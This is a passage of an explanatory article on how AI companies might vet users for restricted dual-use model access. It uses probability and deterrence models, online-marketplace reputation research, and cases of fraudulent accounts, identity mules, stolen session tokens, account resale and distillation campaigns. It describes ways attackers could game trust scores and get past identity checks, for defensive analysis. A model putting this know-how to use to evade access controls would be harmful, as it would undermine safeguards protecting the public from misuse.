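Suppose that one applicant in 10,000 to an AI company's trusted-access programme is malicious. Each month, the company's monitoring wrongly flags 0.5 percent of honest users and correctly flags 5 percent of careless attackers. (All these figures are invented.) An honest user has a 94.2 percent chance of twelve clean months (0.995¹²), and a careless attacker has a 54.0 percent chance (0.95¹²). The same odds calculation that weighs evidence of a legitimate need, known as Bayes' rule, gives:

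Odds that a user is malicious after a clean year = (1 ÷ 9,999) × (0.540 ÷ 0.942) ≈ 1 ÷ 17,400

A clean year reduces the risk only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 17,400. To reduce it tenfold, the company would have to wait about 50 months.

In a programme with a million users, 100 would be attackers. After a year, 54 attackers and about 941,500 honest users would still have clean records. The monitoring would have flagged the other 46 attackers, along with about 58,400 honest users. About one in 1,270 flagged users would be an attacker, so a single flag is weak evidence too.

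Cabral considers a market in which honest sellers' products sometimes break. If buyers boycotted a seller forever after one breakdown, no seller would survive, but if they never reacted, sellers would have no reason to make good products. In Cabral's simplest solution, buyers stay away just long enough to make cheating unprofitable. For an AI company, this suggests responding to an ambiguous flag with a review or a short suspension, though a short suspension wouldn't deter someone who already has the answer they wanted.

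The calculation so far assumes that attackers are careless. A careful attacker can spend the year on routine programming and trigger no more flags than an honest user. Both then have a 94.2 percent chance of a clean record, so a clean record leaves the odds that a user is an attacker at 1 in 10,000. If attackers also avoided the mistakes that get honest users flagged, they would never be flagged, and a clean record would slightly *raise* the odds, to about 1 in 9,400.

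If half of the 100 attackers were careless and half were careful, about 27 careless and 47 careful ones would still have clean records after a year. Careful attackers would then make up nearly two-thirds of those remaining, up from half at the start. The company would face fewer attackers, but those left would be harder to catch on average.

A lender's records are more informative than an AI company's, partly because unreliable borrowers often run out of money and miss payments, which they can't easily hide. Thieves also have something to take at the lowest level, such as $700 from a card with a $700 limit. In Hua and Watson's model, starting small exposes bad workers only because they gain something from betrayal even at low stakes. But someone who wants help with a pathogen may have no use for an access level that allows malware analysis, so the company learns very little if they don't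 misuse it.

A record is more useful if it includes chances to misbehave that an attacker would have wanted to take. Suppose Peter Lang, the invented security tester, finds three serious flaws in a hospital's network, and the hospital confirms that he reported all of them. A criminal would have been tempted to keep one of them secret, so the three confirmed reports are better evidence of honesty than three years of routine programming, which an attacker could do as easily as an honest person.

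### What does the user have to lose?

A company doesn't have to know whether users are honest if the threat of losing access is enough to keep them from abusing it. Let v be the value of access to the user in each period and G the one-time gain from abuse. A user who loses access gives up vδ next period, vδ² in the period after, and so on. These losses add up to vδ/(1−δ), so abuse pays when:

G > vδ ÷ (1 − δ)

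Hua and Watson use an equivalent condition to separate good workers from bad ones. Their version counts the whole payoff from betrayal, while G counts only the gain beyond what the user would have earned in that period anyway.

In an example with invented figures, a fraudster who earns $500 a month from legitimate use of the model and has a monthly discount factor (δ) of 0.98 would lose $24,500 if their access ended. That loss would outweigh the gain from a $10,000 theft but not from a $50,000 one.

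That assumes the company always notices the abuse. If it catches only one abuse in five, the expected loss falls to $4,900, and the $10,000 theft becomes profitable. If the fraudster can open another account under a new name, they lose little more than the time it takes to rebuild a record. The value v also counts only what this access offers beyond the next-best option, so a similar model without checks would weaken the threat of losing access. But a fraudster whose real name the company knows may also be deterred by fear of prosecution.

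The company can therefore reduce fraud by making abuse easier to detect, making new identities harder to get, limiting how much a user can steal at once, or giving long-standing users benefits they would hate to lose.

Almost none of this deters someone who wants to kill a large number of people. For them, G isn't money, and no subscription is likely to be worth more to them than G. They may also expect to be dead or in prison afterwards, which makes δ close to zero. With a δ of 0.1, losing access worth $500 a month costs them only about $56. Even if access were worth $50,000 a month, the loss would be less than $6,000.

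Someone planning a single attack may willingly wait a year for access but not care whether they still have it the day after the attack. The simple formula does not capture this because it uses a single δ for a user's whole future. A probation period will therefore work better against fraudsters who want to keep their accounts than against this kind of attacker.

### Which AI uses can a company meter?

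A credit limit caps the loss if the lender misjudges a borrower. A bank that raises a limit from $700 to $1,000 risks another $300, and can watch what the borrower does before raising it again. An AI company can use this approach only where the harm depends on how much someone uses the model.

| Use | What the company could limit | Would the limit cap the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing scam messages | Messages per day | Largely, because each victim takes more messages |
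| Running an attack on a network | Hours of use and which systems the model may attack | Largely, if the attacker needs the model throughout |
| Searching software for flaws | Number of projects scanned | Partly, because one flaw in a popular program can affect millions of computers |
| Designing proteins | Designs per day | Partly, because fewer designs mean fewer chances of a harmful one that works |
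| Explaining how to make a pathogen more dangerous | Questions per day | Hardly, because one answer may be enough and the user can keep it |

Breaking a dangerous explanation into smaller parts delays misuse but doesn't prevent it. A user who needs 20 answers and can get one a day will have them all in less than three weeks. They keep every answer, and they don't have to reveal their purpose before they get the last one.

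When a company can't divide a capability, it has to give full access or none. Hua and Watson show that trust can break down completely in this case if too few people are good. AI companies probably have far more honest users than attackers, but a single attack could do enormous harm. In the example above, even if every attacker were careless, a clean year would change the decision only if the harm from one attack were between about 10,000 and 17,400 times the benefit of an honest user's access. Below that range, the company could have given access at the start, and above it, the record still isn't good enough.

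Today's cyber programmes already have some limits, such as Anthropic's seat caps, but these don't increase a user's allowance as the record grows.

A metered programme might treat Peter more like a new borrower. The company could let him run the model against one hospital's network, on dates the hospital had confirmed. If the hospital was satisfied with his work, he could test two networks next time, and later perhaps five. While he used the company's own tools, only the listed hospitals would be at risk if the company had misjudged him. But he could copy a working exploit and use it elsewhere, so the company would also have to limit which code he could take away.

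## What do online marketplaces show about trust scores?

Trust scores help strangers trade with each other, even when the scores are crude. But sellers have learned to buy good scores and abandon accounts with bad ones, and average scores tend to rise over time, partly because buyers give higher ratings without being any happier. Marketplaces can correct some of these problems because buyers usually notice when a seller cheats them, and can complain. An AI company that scored its users would rarely get such complaints, so its scores would be easier to fake and harder to check.

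### How eBay turned sales into a score

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes how eBay scored its users in the site's early years. After an auction, the buyer and seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. A seller's score was the number of different people who had given them a positive rating minus the number who had given them a negative one. eBay displayed the score with every item the seller listed, so buyers saw it before they bid.

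Buyers on online marketplaces normally pay first and can't inspect the goods, so they need some reason to trust the seller. Like a credit record, a seller's score shows how they have behaved so far and gives them a reason to keep behaving well. A dishonest eBay seller can lose the trust of millions of people they have never dealt with, many more than would hear about a dishonest shop in a small town.

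Subtracting negative ratings from positive ones can hide a bad record. For example, a seller with 2,000 positive and 100 negative ratings would have a score of 1,900, the same as a seller with 1,900 positive ratings and no complaints. In 2003, eBay began to show the percentage of positive ratings alongside the net score. That percentage would be about 95 percent for the first seller and 100 percent for the second.

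### What is a good score worth?

Resnick and colleagues measured the value of a good score with help from a coauthor, John Swanson, who sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a score above 2,000 with a single negative rating. Swanson prepared matched pairs of postcard lots and sold one lot from each pair under his own name and the other under one of seven new names. He decided at random which lot went under which name, and he gave every buyer the same service.

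Across 198 pairs of lots, Swanson sold 63 percent of those listed under his established name and 56 percent of those listed under new names. Buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1 percent more for lots under the established name, or a little over $1.20 on a typical lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1 to 19 percent. Some of the premium may come from buyers who already knew Swanson, since his former customers bid more often on lots under his established name.

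A few good ratings didn't seem to help the new names. Each collected up to 17 during the experiment, but buyers offered them no more than before.

Bad ratings made no measurable difference either. The researchers bought lots from three of the new names and left one or two complaints about each. These names sold 14 of 35 lots, while new names without complaints sold 16 of 35. The sample was small. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score and never clicked through to the details.

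Those buyers were missing useful information. In one day of eBay sales from 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no earlier neutral or negative ones got a neutral or negative rating on 0.71 percent of sales. Similar sellers with exactly one earlier neutral or negative rating got another on 2.50 percent of sales, about three and a half times as often.

*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed eBay sellers over time and found larger effects. Sellers' sales grew by 5 percent a week before their first negative rating and shrank by 8 percent a week after it. If those rates lasted ten weeks, a seller with 100 sales a week would end up with 163 at the first rate and 43 at the second. Some of the drop may have another cause, because a seller whose service is getting worse could lose customers even without the rating.

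Later negative ratings arrived 25 percent faster than the first and did much less damage. A seller who has lost a perfect record may take less care because there is less to protect. Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave, and in their last weeks they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Some may have been exploiting their reputation before leaving, as in a bust-out, while others may just have neglected their last orders.

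How eBay displayed the information also mattered. According to Resnick and colleagues, an earlier version of Cabral and Hortacsu's study found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay started to show percentages.

### Why free identities make every newcomer suspect

A bad score is a weak punishment if the seller can open a new account. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group banished her, she joined another.

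They analyse the problem with a simple game. In each period, people meet in random pairs, and each person either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. A fraction α of the people leave after each period and newcomers replace them. Anyone can look up the past actions recorded under a name.

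If people can't change their names, the community can welcome newcomers and punish only those who have cheated. This no longer works when people can easily change names, because a cheat can take the 2 points, register again and be welcomed as a newcomer. The community then has to make starting again unpleasant for everyone, including real newcomers, because it can't tell them from returning cheats.

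Friedman and Resnick call this paying your dues. In their game, established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it. On eBay, new sellers might pay their dues by accepting lower prices. The lower prices Swanson got under new names look like an example.

The dues have to be high enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose α is 10 percent, and established members cheat newcomers with probability *q*. Someone who cheats an established member gains 1 extra point now. They have a 90 percent chance of still being around in the next period, when they would have to start again as a newcomer. In nine meetings out of ten, they would face an established member and lose 2*q* points on average. In the tenth, they would meet another newcomer and miss the *q* points that an established member would have gained. Altogether, starting again costs them 1.9*q*, so cheating doesn't pay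 if:

0.9 × 1.9 × *q* ≥ 1

This means that *q* must be at least 0.58, so established members have to cheat newcomers more than half the time. For any α, in a large community where mistakes are rare, the rule is:

*q* ≥ 1 ÷ ((1 − α) × (2 − α))

Because of the dues, the community loses α ÷ (2 − α) of the value of full cooperation, where α is the share of members who leave in each period. The loss is about 5 percent when a tenth of the members leave in each period, and about 14 percent when a quarter do.

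Under a kinder rule, everyone would cooperate, newcomers included, under the threat that the whole community would stop cooperating forever if anyone cheated. This could work if nobody ever made a mistake, but a single vandal, or someone who pressed the wrong key, would end cooperation for everybody. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than making newcomers accept worse treatment at first.

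Identity verification changes this result because it makes a new name harder to get. If every person could have only one name, newcomers wouldn't have to accept worse treatment at all. Real checks are weaker than that, but even a partial barrier helps. Suppose a cheat loses the equivalent of half a point by getting a second identity past the check. In the example above, established members would then need to cheat newcomers only 32 percent of the time. If the loss were about 1.1 points, they wouldn't need to cheat newcomers at all.

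A company could also charge everyone an entry fee, but the fee has to be large enough to deter the richest cheat. If a rich person cares about a dollar one-hundredth as much as a poor person does, the fee would have to be a hundred times what would deter the poor person, who would then stay away. A subscription price is a weak barrier for an AI company for the same reason, since a state-sponsored hacking group could easily pay a bill that a student couldn't afford.

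Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution gives each person a single pseudonym for each community. An intermediary would check each person's identity without learning their pseudonym. A ban would then last, and members wouldn't have to reveal their names to each other.

So identity checks can benefit honest newcomers as well as protect everyone else. When a company knows that banned users can't easily return, it has less reason to treat each new user as one of them. This argument is weaker where a single answer could do great harm, because the company may have to distrust newcomers even if nobody can return under a new name.

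### How sellers buy a reputation

Sellers can fake a good trust score. On Taobao, the largest Chinese marketplace for sales between individuals, a seller earned one point for each completed sale with a good rating. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation*, infiltrated five underground websites where sellers hired people to make fake purchases. The hired buyer placed an order and left a glowing review, but the seller sent an empty parcel or nothing.

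In two months of 2014, more than 11,000 sellers posted at least 219,165 fake-purchase jobs, for goods worth over $3.4 million. The websites that hosted the jobs earned at least $46,438, or about 21 cents per job. Sellers who used these websites built their reputations at least ten times as fast as legitimate sellers, and Taobao caught and penalised 2.2 percent of them.

One of the websites had also launched a faster service. For less than $100, a seller could gain in a day the reputation that a legitimate seller would need at least a year to earn. The websites also sold Taobao buyer accounts with some age and purchase history for 20 to 50 cents each, so an account's age was weak evidence that it could be trusted. Taobao may have become better at catching fake sales since 2014, but the study shows that a long record can be faked cheaply when its parts are for sale.

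Sellers on Amazon can buy reviews. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio collected data on large private groups, on Facebook and elsewhere, where sellers recruit reviewers. Sellers bought reviews for many kinds of products, including some that already had high ratings and plenty of reviews. The products' average ratings and review counts then rose significantly, but only for a short time. Using a temporary change in Amazon's policy, the researchers estimated that buying reviews had a large effect on sales.

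When sellers stopped buying reviews, their average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, especially for newer products. Sherry He and colleagues conclude that most of the products were low quality. Disappointed customers eventually corrected the ratings, but only after buying the products.

People could also build a record cheaply and legally on eBay, because the site added the ratings they earned as buyers to those they earned as sellers. The 2004 version of Cabral and Hortacsu's paper suggests that good sellers in particular benefit from earning positive feedback as buyers before they start selling. Buying a few cheap items and paying promptly is easy, but it reveals little about whether someone will send a customer a $1,000 laptop.

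### Why almost everyone gets a good score

On eBay, buyers gave sellers a negative rating only about 1 percent of the time. Most sales probably did go well, but according to Friedman and Resnick, eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, had to urge users to leave negative ratings when a seller deserved one, apparently because they feared getting one in return. After one sale went wrong, the seller sent the buyer a cheque for more than the price of the item and asked them not to leave a negative comment.

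Scores can also rise over time without sellers getting better. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found in *Reputation Inflation* that average seller ratings had risen substantially in five online marketplaces. In one marketplace, they had enough data to separate real improvement from more generous rating, and generosity explained much of the increase. A buyer who insists on 4.8 stars then gets less protection than before, because more mediocre sellers reach 4.8.

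### How marketplaces responded

In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings, which removed their most obvious way to retaliate against bad reviews. eBay lost little information, because sellers who wait for payment before shipping risk little from a bad buyer. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned buying and selling fake reviews.

Another approach is to measure quality in ways that don't depend on complaints. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, point out that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. The economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis made use of this silence in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), a study of eBay. They counted every sale, including those that buyers never rated:

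Usual percentage = positive ratings ÷ (positive ratings + negative ratings)

Effective percentage = positive ratings ÷ all sales

Suppose two sellers each make 100 sales and get one negative rating, but one gets 80 positive ratings and the other gets 50. Their usual percentages, which are positive ratings as a share of all ratings, are almost identical at 98.8 and 98.0. Their effective percentages, which are positive ratings as a share of all sales, are 80 and 50, which suggests that the second seller has many more unhappy customers who left no rating.

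In a large experiment, eBay moved sellers who did well on this measure higher in some buyers' search results. Those buyers were more likely to return to the site. The measure worked partly because sellers couldn't see it. If eBay had published it, sellers could have pestered silent customers for ratings or bought fake ones.

Even with good data, it is unclear how long a track record needs to be. Hui and colleagues note that we don't yet know how many sales it takes before ratings show what kind of seller someone is.

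### What could an AI company's score count?

Marketplace scores depend on a victim who knows about the bad transaction and can name the seller. An AI company's customer is the person who might do the harm, and they will be satisfied if the model helps them. The victim is somebody else, such as a hospital whose files a criminal has encrypted, and the hospital will rarely know which model the criminal used. eBay can treat a customer's silence as a hint of disappointment, but an AI company can't infer anything about a particular user from a hospital's silence.

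An AI company could use other evidence, but each kind has its own weakness.

| What the score counts | How an attacker could game it | How it could fail an honest specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the account | Wait, or buy an old account | A newly hired tester starts with nothing |
| Number of unflagged requests | Write a script that asks harmless questions | Someone who rarely needs the model stays at the bottom |
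| Share of requests that filters flag | Hide the flagged requests among harmless ones | Malware analysts trigger more flags than web developers |
| Reports of abuse from outsiders | Attack people who can't trace the model | A competitor could send a false report |
| Good work that a third party confirms | Report minor flaws and keep a serious one | A client may insist on secrecy |

Harmless requests would be even easier to produce than fake sales on Taobao, because a fake sale needed a second person. Suppose a user makes 100 requests and the company's filters flag three, so 97 percent are clean. If the user then runs a script that asks 9,900 ordinary programming questions, the clean share rises to 99.97 percent, but the three flagged requests are just as worrying as before.

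A company could limit this by keeping a separate record for each dual-use capability, so that years of web development wouldn't count towards access to virology. This would avoid eBay's mistake of adding purchases and sales together. But it would leave many users with almost no relevant record, since the model refuses the requests from which the company would learn most about them.

Flags can also make honest specialists look worse than attackers. Peter Lang, the invented hospital tester, works with attack code all day. Suppose the filters wrongly flag 2 percent of a tester's sessions and 0.05 percent of a web developer's. After 500 sessions, Peter would have about ten flags, and a typical web developer would have none. If the company removed everyone with more than five flags, it would lose most of its honest testers and keep an attacker who had done only web development.

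It would be fairer to compare Peter with other testers, because ten flags is normal for them. But the company would first have to check that he was a tester. Otherwise, attackers would claim to be testers and get the more generous limit.

A trust score can also be too high because harm appears late. If someone uses the model to write an exploit in March and attacks a company with it in October, their score can keep rising for seven months. If the exploit is for a flaw that nobody else has noticed, the victim may discover the attack much later or never. An AI company should therefore treat a recent record of sensitive work as provisional and be able to reopen old decisions, which requires keeping enough data to connect an attack to the account.

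Scores could also inflate without generous raters. If the company improves its filters and halves the number of wrong flags, nearly everyone's score goes up, although no user has become more trustworthy. More people then pass the same threshold. The company could check for this by regularly having experts review the work of a random sample of users with a given score. If the experts found more problems at that score than a year earlier, the company would need to raise the threshold.

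If anyone can open a new account for free, scores below the starting score have little effect. When new users start at 50, someone whose score falls to 20 can open another account and return to 50. The company can therefore punish misuse only by taking away something that a new account doesn't have. Verifying users' identities makes lower scores more effective, because users can't escape them so easily.

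The company also has a reason to review flags on new accounts first, because among the eBay sellers with short histories, one earlier problem was associated with more than triple the rate of complaints.

### Should the company publish its criteria?

Honest users benefit from knowing what affects their scores. Peter can ask hospitals to confirm his work if he knows that confirmations matter, and he can challenge a mistake if the company tells him what lowered his score. Published rules also deter users more effectively, because users who don't know that an activity puts their access at risk have no reason to avoid it.

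On the other hand, a published formula shows attackers what to fake. Taobao gave sellers a point for each completed sale with a good rating, and the underground websites sold fake sales with good ratings. If an AI company announced that 200 clean requests would unlock the next level, it could expect attackers to send 200 clean requests from many accounts. If the criteria are secret, an attacker has to behave well in many more ways, and may give up or make a mistake.

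But secrecy protects less than it might seem to. Xu and colleagues describe how sellers on the underground websites could insist on workers with older accounts, in particular regions, who hadn't made too many fake purchases. The sellers believed this would help them avoid Taobao's penalties. Organised attackers can also run many accounts, change one thing at a time and see which accounts move up. Peter can't learn the rules this way because he has only one account, so secrecy may hurt him more than them.

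Whether a company should publish a criterion depends on whether knowing it makes it easier to fake. Finding a serious software flaw and getting it fixed is hard even if everyone knows that it counts, so publishing that criterion does little to help people cheat. Publishing the number of flags that triggers a review, or the patterns that the company's filters detect, helps them much more.

A company could therefore publish what evidence it accepts, what conduct leads to a loss of access and how users can appeal, while keeping its thresholds and detection methods secret. Anthropic's published list of evidence for Red Team Access is close to the public part of such a policy. If Peter's score fell, the company could tell him that he had tested a network without a client's confirmation and let him supply the confirmation, without revealing how many such tests lead to a loss of access.

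## How do unapproved people get access?

Unapproved people get access by using false documents, paying someone else to pass the identity check, stealing a session or key, borrowing or buying an approved user's account, or finding a contractor with weak controls. Each route gets around a different check, so a company that blocks one may leave the others open. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary accounts. In the best-known case involving a restricted programme, outsiders reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic announced it.

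| Route | Why the usual check misses it | Defences that help |
|---|---|---|
| False identity document | The document or face looks real to the software | Reading the passport's chip; limits on repeated attempts |
| Real person paid to verify | The document and face are real | Evidence of a professional need; new selfies at unpredictable times |
| Stolen session or key | The thief arrives after sign-in | Short-lived credentials; sessions tied to one device; network restrictions |
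| Approved user who shares or resells | The account holder cooperates | Seat limits; monitoring for several people behind one account |
| Gap at a contractor | The contractor's controls decide who gets in | Separate permission for each person and model |

### Can a false document or face pass?

In a typical online identity verification, software checks whether a photographed document is genuine, then compares the photo on it with a live selfie. Someone can cheat by forging the document, imitating the face of the person it names, or both.

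In *FantasyID*, Korshunov and colleagues (2025) tested software that looks for forged documents. They printed invented ID cards showing real people's faces, photographed them with three devices, and used generative AI tools to make altered versions. They set several existing detectors to wrongly flag about 10 percent of the genuine cards, and at that setting the detectors missed close to half of the forgeries.

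Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 applicants send forgeries. A detector this weak would flag 50 of them and 990 genuine documents, and miss the other 50 forgeries. These were research detectors, and a commercial service that also examines the applicant's device and history may do better.

The selfie check is meant to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera. In 2023, the US standards agency NIST published a test of 82 algorithms from 45 developers against nine kinds of deception, including printed photos and masks. Some algorithms caught two or three kinds, but none caught them all. The algorithms worked only from ordinary images, while a commercial product can also require the applicant to move.

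In *Seeing is Living?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked commercial services with deepfakes, AI-made imitations of a real person's face, and found that most had no specific defence against them. Deepfake tools and detectors have both improved since then, so today's error rates could be higher or lower.

Human reviewers also make many mistakes. White and colleagues (2014) asked Australian passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photos on ID cards, and the officers accepted 14 percent of the photos that showed somebody else. Nightingale and Farid (2022) asked people to tell AI-generated faces from real ones, and the participants were right 48 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A second group that received training was right only 59 percent of the time.

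Reading the chip in a modern passport would be safer. The issuing country signs the chip's data cryptographically, so changing the photo stored there invalidates the signature.

### Paying a real person to pass

Someone who presents their own genuine passport passes all of these tests. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, reported in the newsletter *ChinaTalk* that people in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, buy access from proxy services. These services forward customers' requests through accounts that appear to be elsewhere. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie. According to Qian, agents then travelled to lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people who would pass such checks in person.

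The evidence for this claim is thin. Qian's footnote attributes it to "informal conversations and desk research" and gives no number of recruits. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* repeats the claim without the footnote, so it doesn't count as a second source. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Qian relied largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

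But the claim is plausible, because people have sold their identities this way before. Banks have the same problem with money mules. Qian points to Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to prove that each user is a different human. Dealers collected scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them. Qian also warns that buyers can reuse a recruit's face to open fraudulent financial accounts, leaving the recruit to face the legal consequences.

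Better forgery detection doesn't help against this route, because nothing is forged. An AI company could ask for a new selfie at unpredictable times, which would force the buyer to keep the recruit available. Requiring evidence of a professional need also helps, but mostly at the higher levels. A recruit could get Anthropic's Defense Access by showing a passport and reciting an invented description of security work, but would struggle to produce the recent CVE credit or accreditation that a testing firm can use to qualify for Red Team Access.

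### What can 24,000 accounts do?

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

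The companies allegedly bought access through proxy services. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

These numbers show why a limit on each account achieves little by itself. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts averages about 670 per account for the whole campaign. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report from June, describes a larger case. In a letter to two US senators, Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which could easily pass for ordinary use.

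If Anthropic had limited each account to 13 exchanges a day, the operators would have needed about 50,000 accounts to do the same work, so the limit would have slowed them only if extra accounts were hard to get. Usage per account also varied widely. Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so these must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, and a strict limit might have affected them much more.

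An identity check that limited each person to one account would make this kind of operation much harder, because somebody would have to recruit 25,000 people. It would be less of an obstacle to someone who wants a single dangerous answer, because they would have to recruit only one person.

Anthropic's detection methods have the same limitation. The company identified the campaigns partly by linking accounts that shared payment methods, acted at the same times and sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times. It also saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Someone who asks a few questions from one account leaves no such pattern.

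Anthropic's account is about its competitors, and the company used it to argue for export controls on advanced chips. In its post, Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax only of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions, although Fortune (2026) wrote that it had accused them of violating "corporate law". The post includes no response from the three companies, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, some critics thought it hypocritical to complain about copying when AI developers commonly train on copyrighted material.

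These campaigns didn't need the models that Anthropic reserves for vetted users. But Anthropic says that fraudsters most often set up accounts through its programs for education, startups and security research, and that it has since tightened verification for all three. A program that gives security researchers special treatment can evidently attract people who pretend to be researchers.

Other AI services also attract fake sign-ups. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports more than 105,000 automated attempts to create accounts at one AI video service, from 251 internet addresses. Okta sells software that manages sign-ins and blocks such attempts. The article dates the attempts to between June 2023 and July 2026, but another Okta article, *Inside the underground market for AI access*, puts them in a single month of this year. The monthly rate could therefore be more than 105,000 or fewer than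 3,000. Okta doesn't say how many attempts succeeded.

### Stealing a session instead of a password

After a user signs in, the website gives their browser a session token, a string of characters that keeps them signed in. A thief who copies the token can often use the account without the password or the second sign-in step. Criminals collect session tokens and API keys with infostealers, malicious programs that search an infected computer for saved credentials.

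In August 2026, Okta analysed data stolen from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Criminals had released the data for free to advertise their paid subscriptions.

| Provider | Session tokens found | Not yet expired | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all services | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft, all services | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon, all services | 349 | 254 | 245 |

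Okta concludes that most of the machines held AI-related session tokens, but this is true only if every Google login counts as AI-related, and Google uses the same sign-in for email and its other services. Anthropic tokens, which are a better measure, appeared on about 7 percent of the machines. Okta also found 2,937 encrypted tokens, most of them from OpenAI, and 24 AI service API keys that still worked.

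An unexpired token may still fail if the company has already ended the session or restricts where users can connect from. Okta didn't report how many tokens, if any, belonged to accounts with access to restricted capabilities. But the data came from one fairly small release, and Okta says collecting it didn't require sophisticated methods. Okta also cites a $25,000 bill that a software architect received after a theft.

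Short-lived credentials give a thief less time to use them. If a company replaces its API keys every week, a key stolen at a random moment works for another three and a half days on average. If it uses tokens that last an hour, the average is 30 minutes. But a program usually gets these short-lived tokens by presenting a longer-lived credential, so the company has to protect that too.

Network restrictions make a stolen key useless outside a list of approved internet addresses, so OpenAI's rule for GPT-6 Cyber provides real protection. Alarms triggered only by logins from distant places are weaker, because thieves can disguise their location.

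A newer method, device-bound session credentials, ties a session to the computer where the user signed in, so a copied token doesn't work elsewhere. Chrome has supported it on Windows since March 2026, but each website also has to add support, and Okta says adoption is at an early stage. The method also wouldn't stop malware that stays on the user's computer and sends requests from there.

### What do hardware keys stop?

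Hardware keys protect the sign-in itself very well, because the key checks that the website asking for a login is the real one.

The best field data come from Google. Thomas and Moscicki (2019), in *How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking*, reported on a year-long study that Google carried out with researchers from New York University and the University of California, San Diego. They measured the share of attempted account takeovers that each method blocked:

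| Extra step at sign-in | Automated attacks | Mass phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. Google also told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring keys in early 2017.

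Google sells security keys, and a perfect result in one study doesn't mean that the true risk is zero. People who choose to use keys are also probably more careful than average, but this matters less for the staff figure, because Google made all its staff use them. Together, the results are strong evidence that keys stop phishing, as they were designed to.

OpenAI's requirement that individual Daybreak members use a security key therefore closes an important gap, but only at sign-in. The key doesn't show that its owner passed the identity check honestly, and it doesn't stop a thief who copies a session afterwards. It also doesn't prevent account sharing, because a member can tap the key for a friend.

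The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard for these keys, argues that the keys also make compromised accounts harder and more expensive to create and resell. That seems right for stolen accounts and for sellers who handle thousands of accounts, since those sellers would need thousands of physical keys. But the group promotes these products and gives no field data on resale.

### When an approved user shares or resells

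Suppose Peter Lang, the fictional hospital tester, gets Defense Access and lets two friends use his account. His passport is genuine and he signs in with his own key, so the company can catch him only by noticing signs that several people are using the account, such as activity for 20 hours a day or switching between unrelated projects on different computers.

Commercial resellers do this on a much larger scale. Qian describes operators who divide one subscription among several customers and others who sell users' unused allowances. Okta found that one reseller had left a page open that showed 881 users.

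In these cases, the AI company sees the reseller's connection and not the customer's, so the track record it builds for one account may reflect the conduct of forty strangers. Qian adds that a person could split a harmful task across several proxy accounts, so that no single account shows the whole plan. A ban does little to stop these customers, since the reseller can move them to another account within hours.

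Some customers don't get the model they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), from Germany's CISPA research centre, audited 17 unofficial services that 187 academic papers had used. Qian cites its finding that a service sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37 percent on a medical benchmark, against 84 percent for Google's own service. Qian calls such swapping widespread, but the audit's model-identification tests found evidence of it in only some of the services' offerings. Even so, fewer people reach the strongest models than buy resold access.

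In June 2026, Cyber Security News reported an allegation that someone had resold access to an unreleased Anthropic model within hours of approved testers receiving it. VPNCentral's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* advises treating the details as allegations, because Anthropic had made no public statement.

Seat limits restrict how many people an organisation can officially add, but several people may share one seat. A company needs to monitor approved accounts to detect this, and it can look for signs of sharing even when every request is harmless.

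### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

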